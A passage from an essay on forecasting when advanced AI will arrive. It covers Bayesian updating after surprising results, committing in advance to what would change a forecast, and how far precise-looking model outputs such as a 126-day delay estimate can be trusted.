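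A big surprise is evidence against the model as well as its inputs, but filtering assumes that only the inputs were wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given 90% to the model being right and 10% to it leaving out something important, and that the surprising result had a 4% chance in the first case and a 30% chance in the second (all illustrative). After the result, the probability that the model leaves out something important rises to about 45%. The group looked for reasons why its model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. A forecaster in that position should give substantial weight to the simpler extrapolations and keep a wide range.

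Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He noted that when progress is accelerating, small differences in the acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the METR report "is missing too much". Readers who can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed should use a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than METR's own staff would.

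### Naming the evidence in advance

Deciding beforehand what would change a forecast makes it harder to explain away awkward results. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast of a jump is 35%, and that companies are 60% likely to announce unusually large training runs if a jump is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. An announcement should then raise the forecast to 52%, and its absence should lower the forecast to 24%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 35%, so if every result a forecaster can imagine would raise the forecast, the forecast is already too low.

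In December 2025 Kokotajlo published a list of this kind. He would expect AI to advance sooner if test trends kept up their pace or AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The trends did keep up, and in April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Part of that move followed the list, since they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been good judgement, but nobody could have predicted it from the list, and changing a threshold after seeing a result leaves more room for hindsight.

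A year without a jump in capabilities can also be evidence. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of very early automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. The year also made METR's steady trend look more reliable, which was a reason to raise the probability of automation by 2033, but not enough to outweigh the other evidence. Vague forecasts take more work to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first works out what the company's prediction of "powerful AI" means, then what should happen beforehand if it is right, so that readers can start checking it before the final date.

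### False precision

Many people distrust such numbers because they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own research. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The project's forecast date for superintelligence had recently moved by much more than that, so stating the delay to the exact day seems absurd.

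The objection is right about the last digits. Davidson prints two significant figures in his tables but thinks only the first is meaningful. The difference between the dates from two runs of a model can still be more reliable than either date, because many errors affect both runs equally. Gould and Bostock's conclusion also doesn't depend on the exact figure. They wanted to know whether the wait would gain a year or two, as Amodei had hoped pacing might, and the answer would be the same whether the delay were 90 days or 160. The answer would change if the model had the wrong structure, which extra digits can't fix.

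A stronger form of the objection is that numbers make guesses look more reliable than they are. The usual reply is that forecasters who avoid numbers are still guessing. A forecaster who writes that a jump is "a real possibility" might mean 5% or 40%, and readers can't see which assumption to dispute. Explicit models also make mistakes easier to find. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, it found that it had previously assumed, wrongly, that research would not get harder as the easy discoveries ran out. Correcting this and other problems delayed its forecast date for full coding automation by three to five years, more than the new data did.

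But that episode also supports the critics, because the dates had depended more on modelling choices than on evidence. By November 2026, the group's forecasts had moved most of the way back. Finding a real mistake had made the model easier to defend, but it had not made the dates more accurate.

It helps to round the result and show how much it changes with the inputs. In the worked example the forecast was 35%, but slower growth in compute alone would have cut the starting rate to 17%, and stronger assumptions about the history would have raised the final figure to 51%. The forecast could reasonably be reported as "about one in three, and plausibly anywhere from one in six to one in two."
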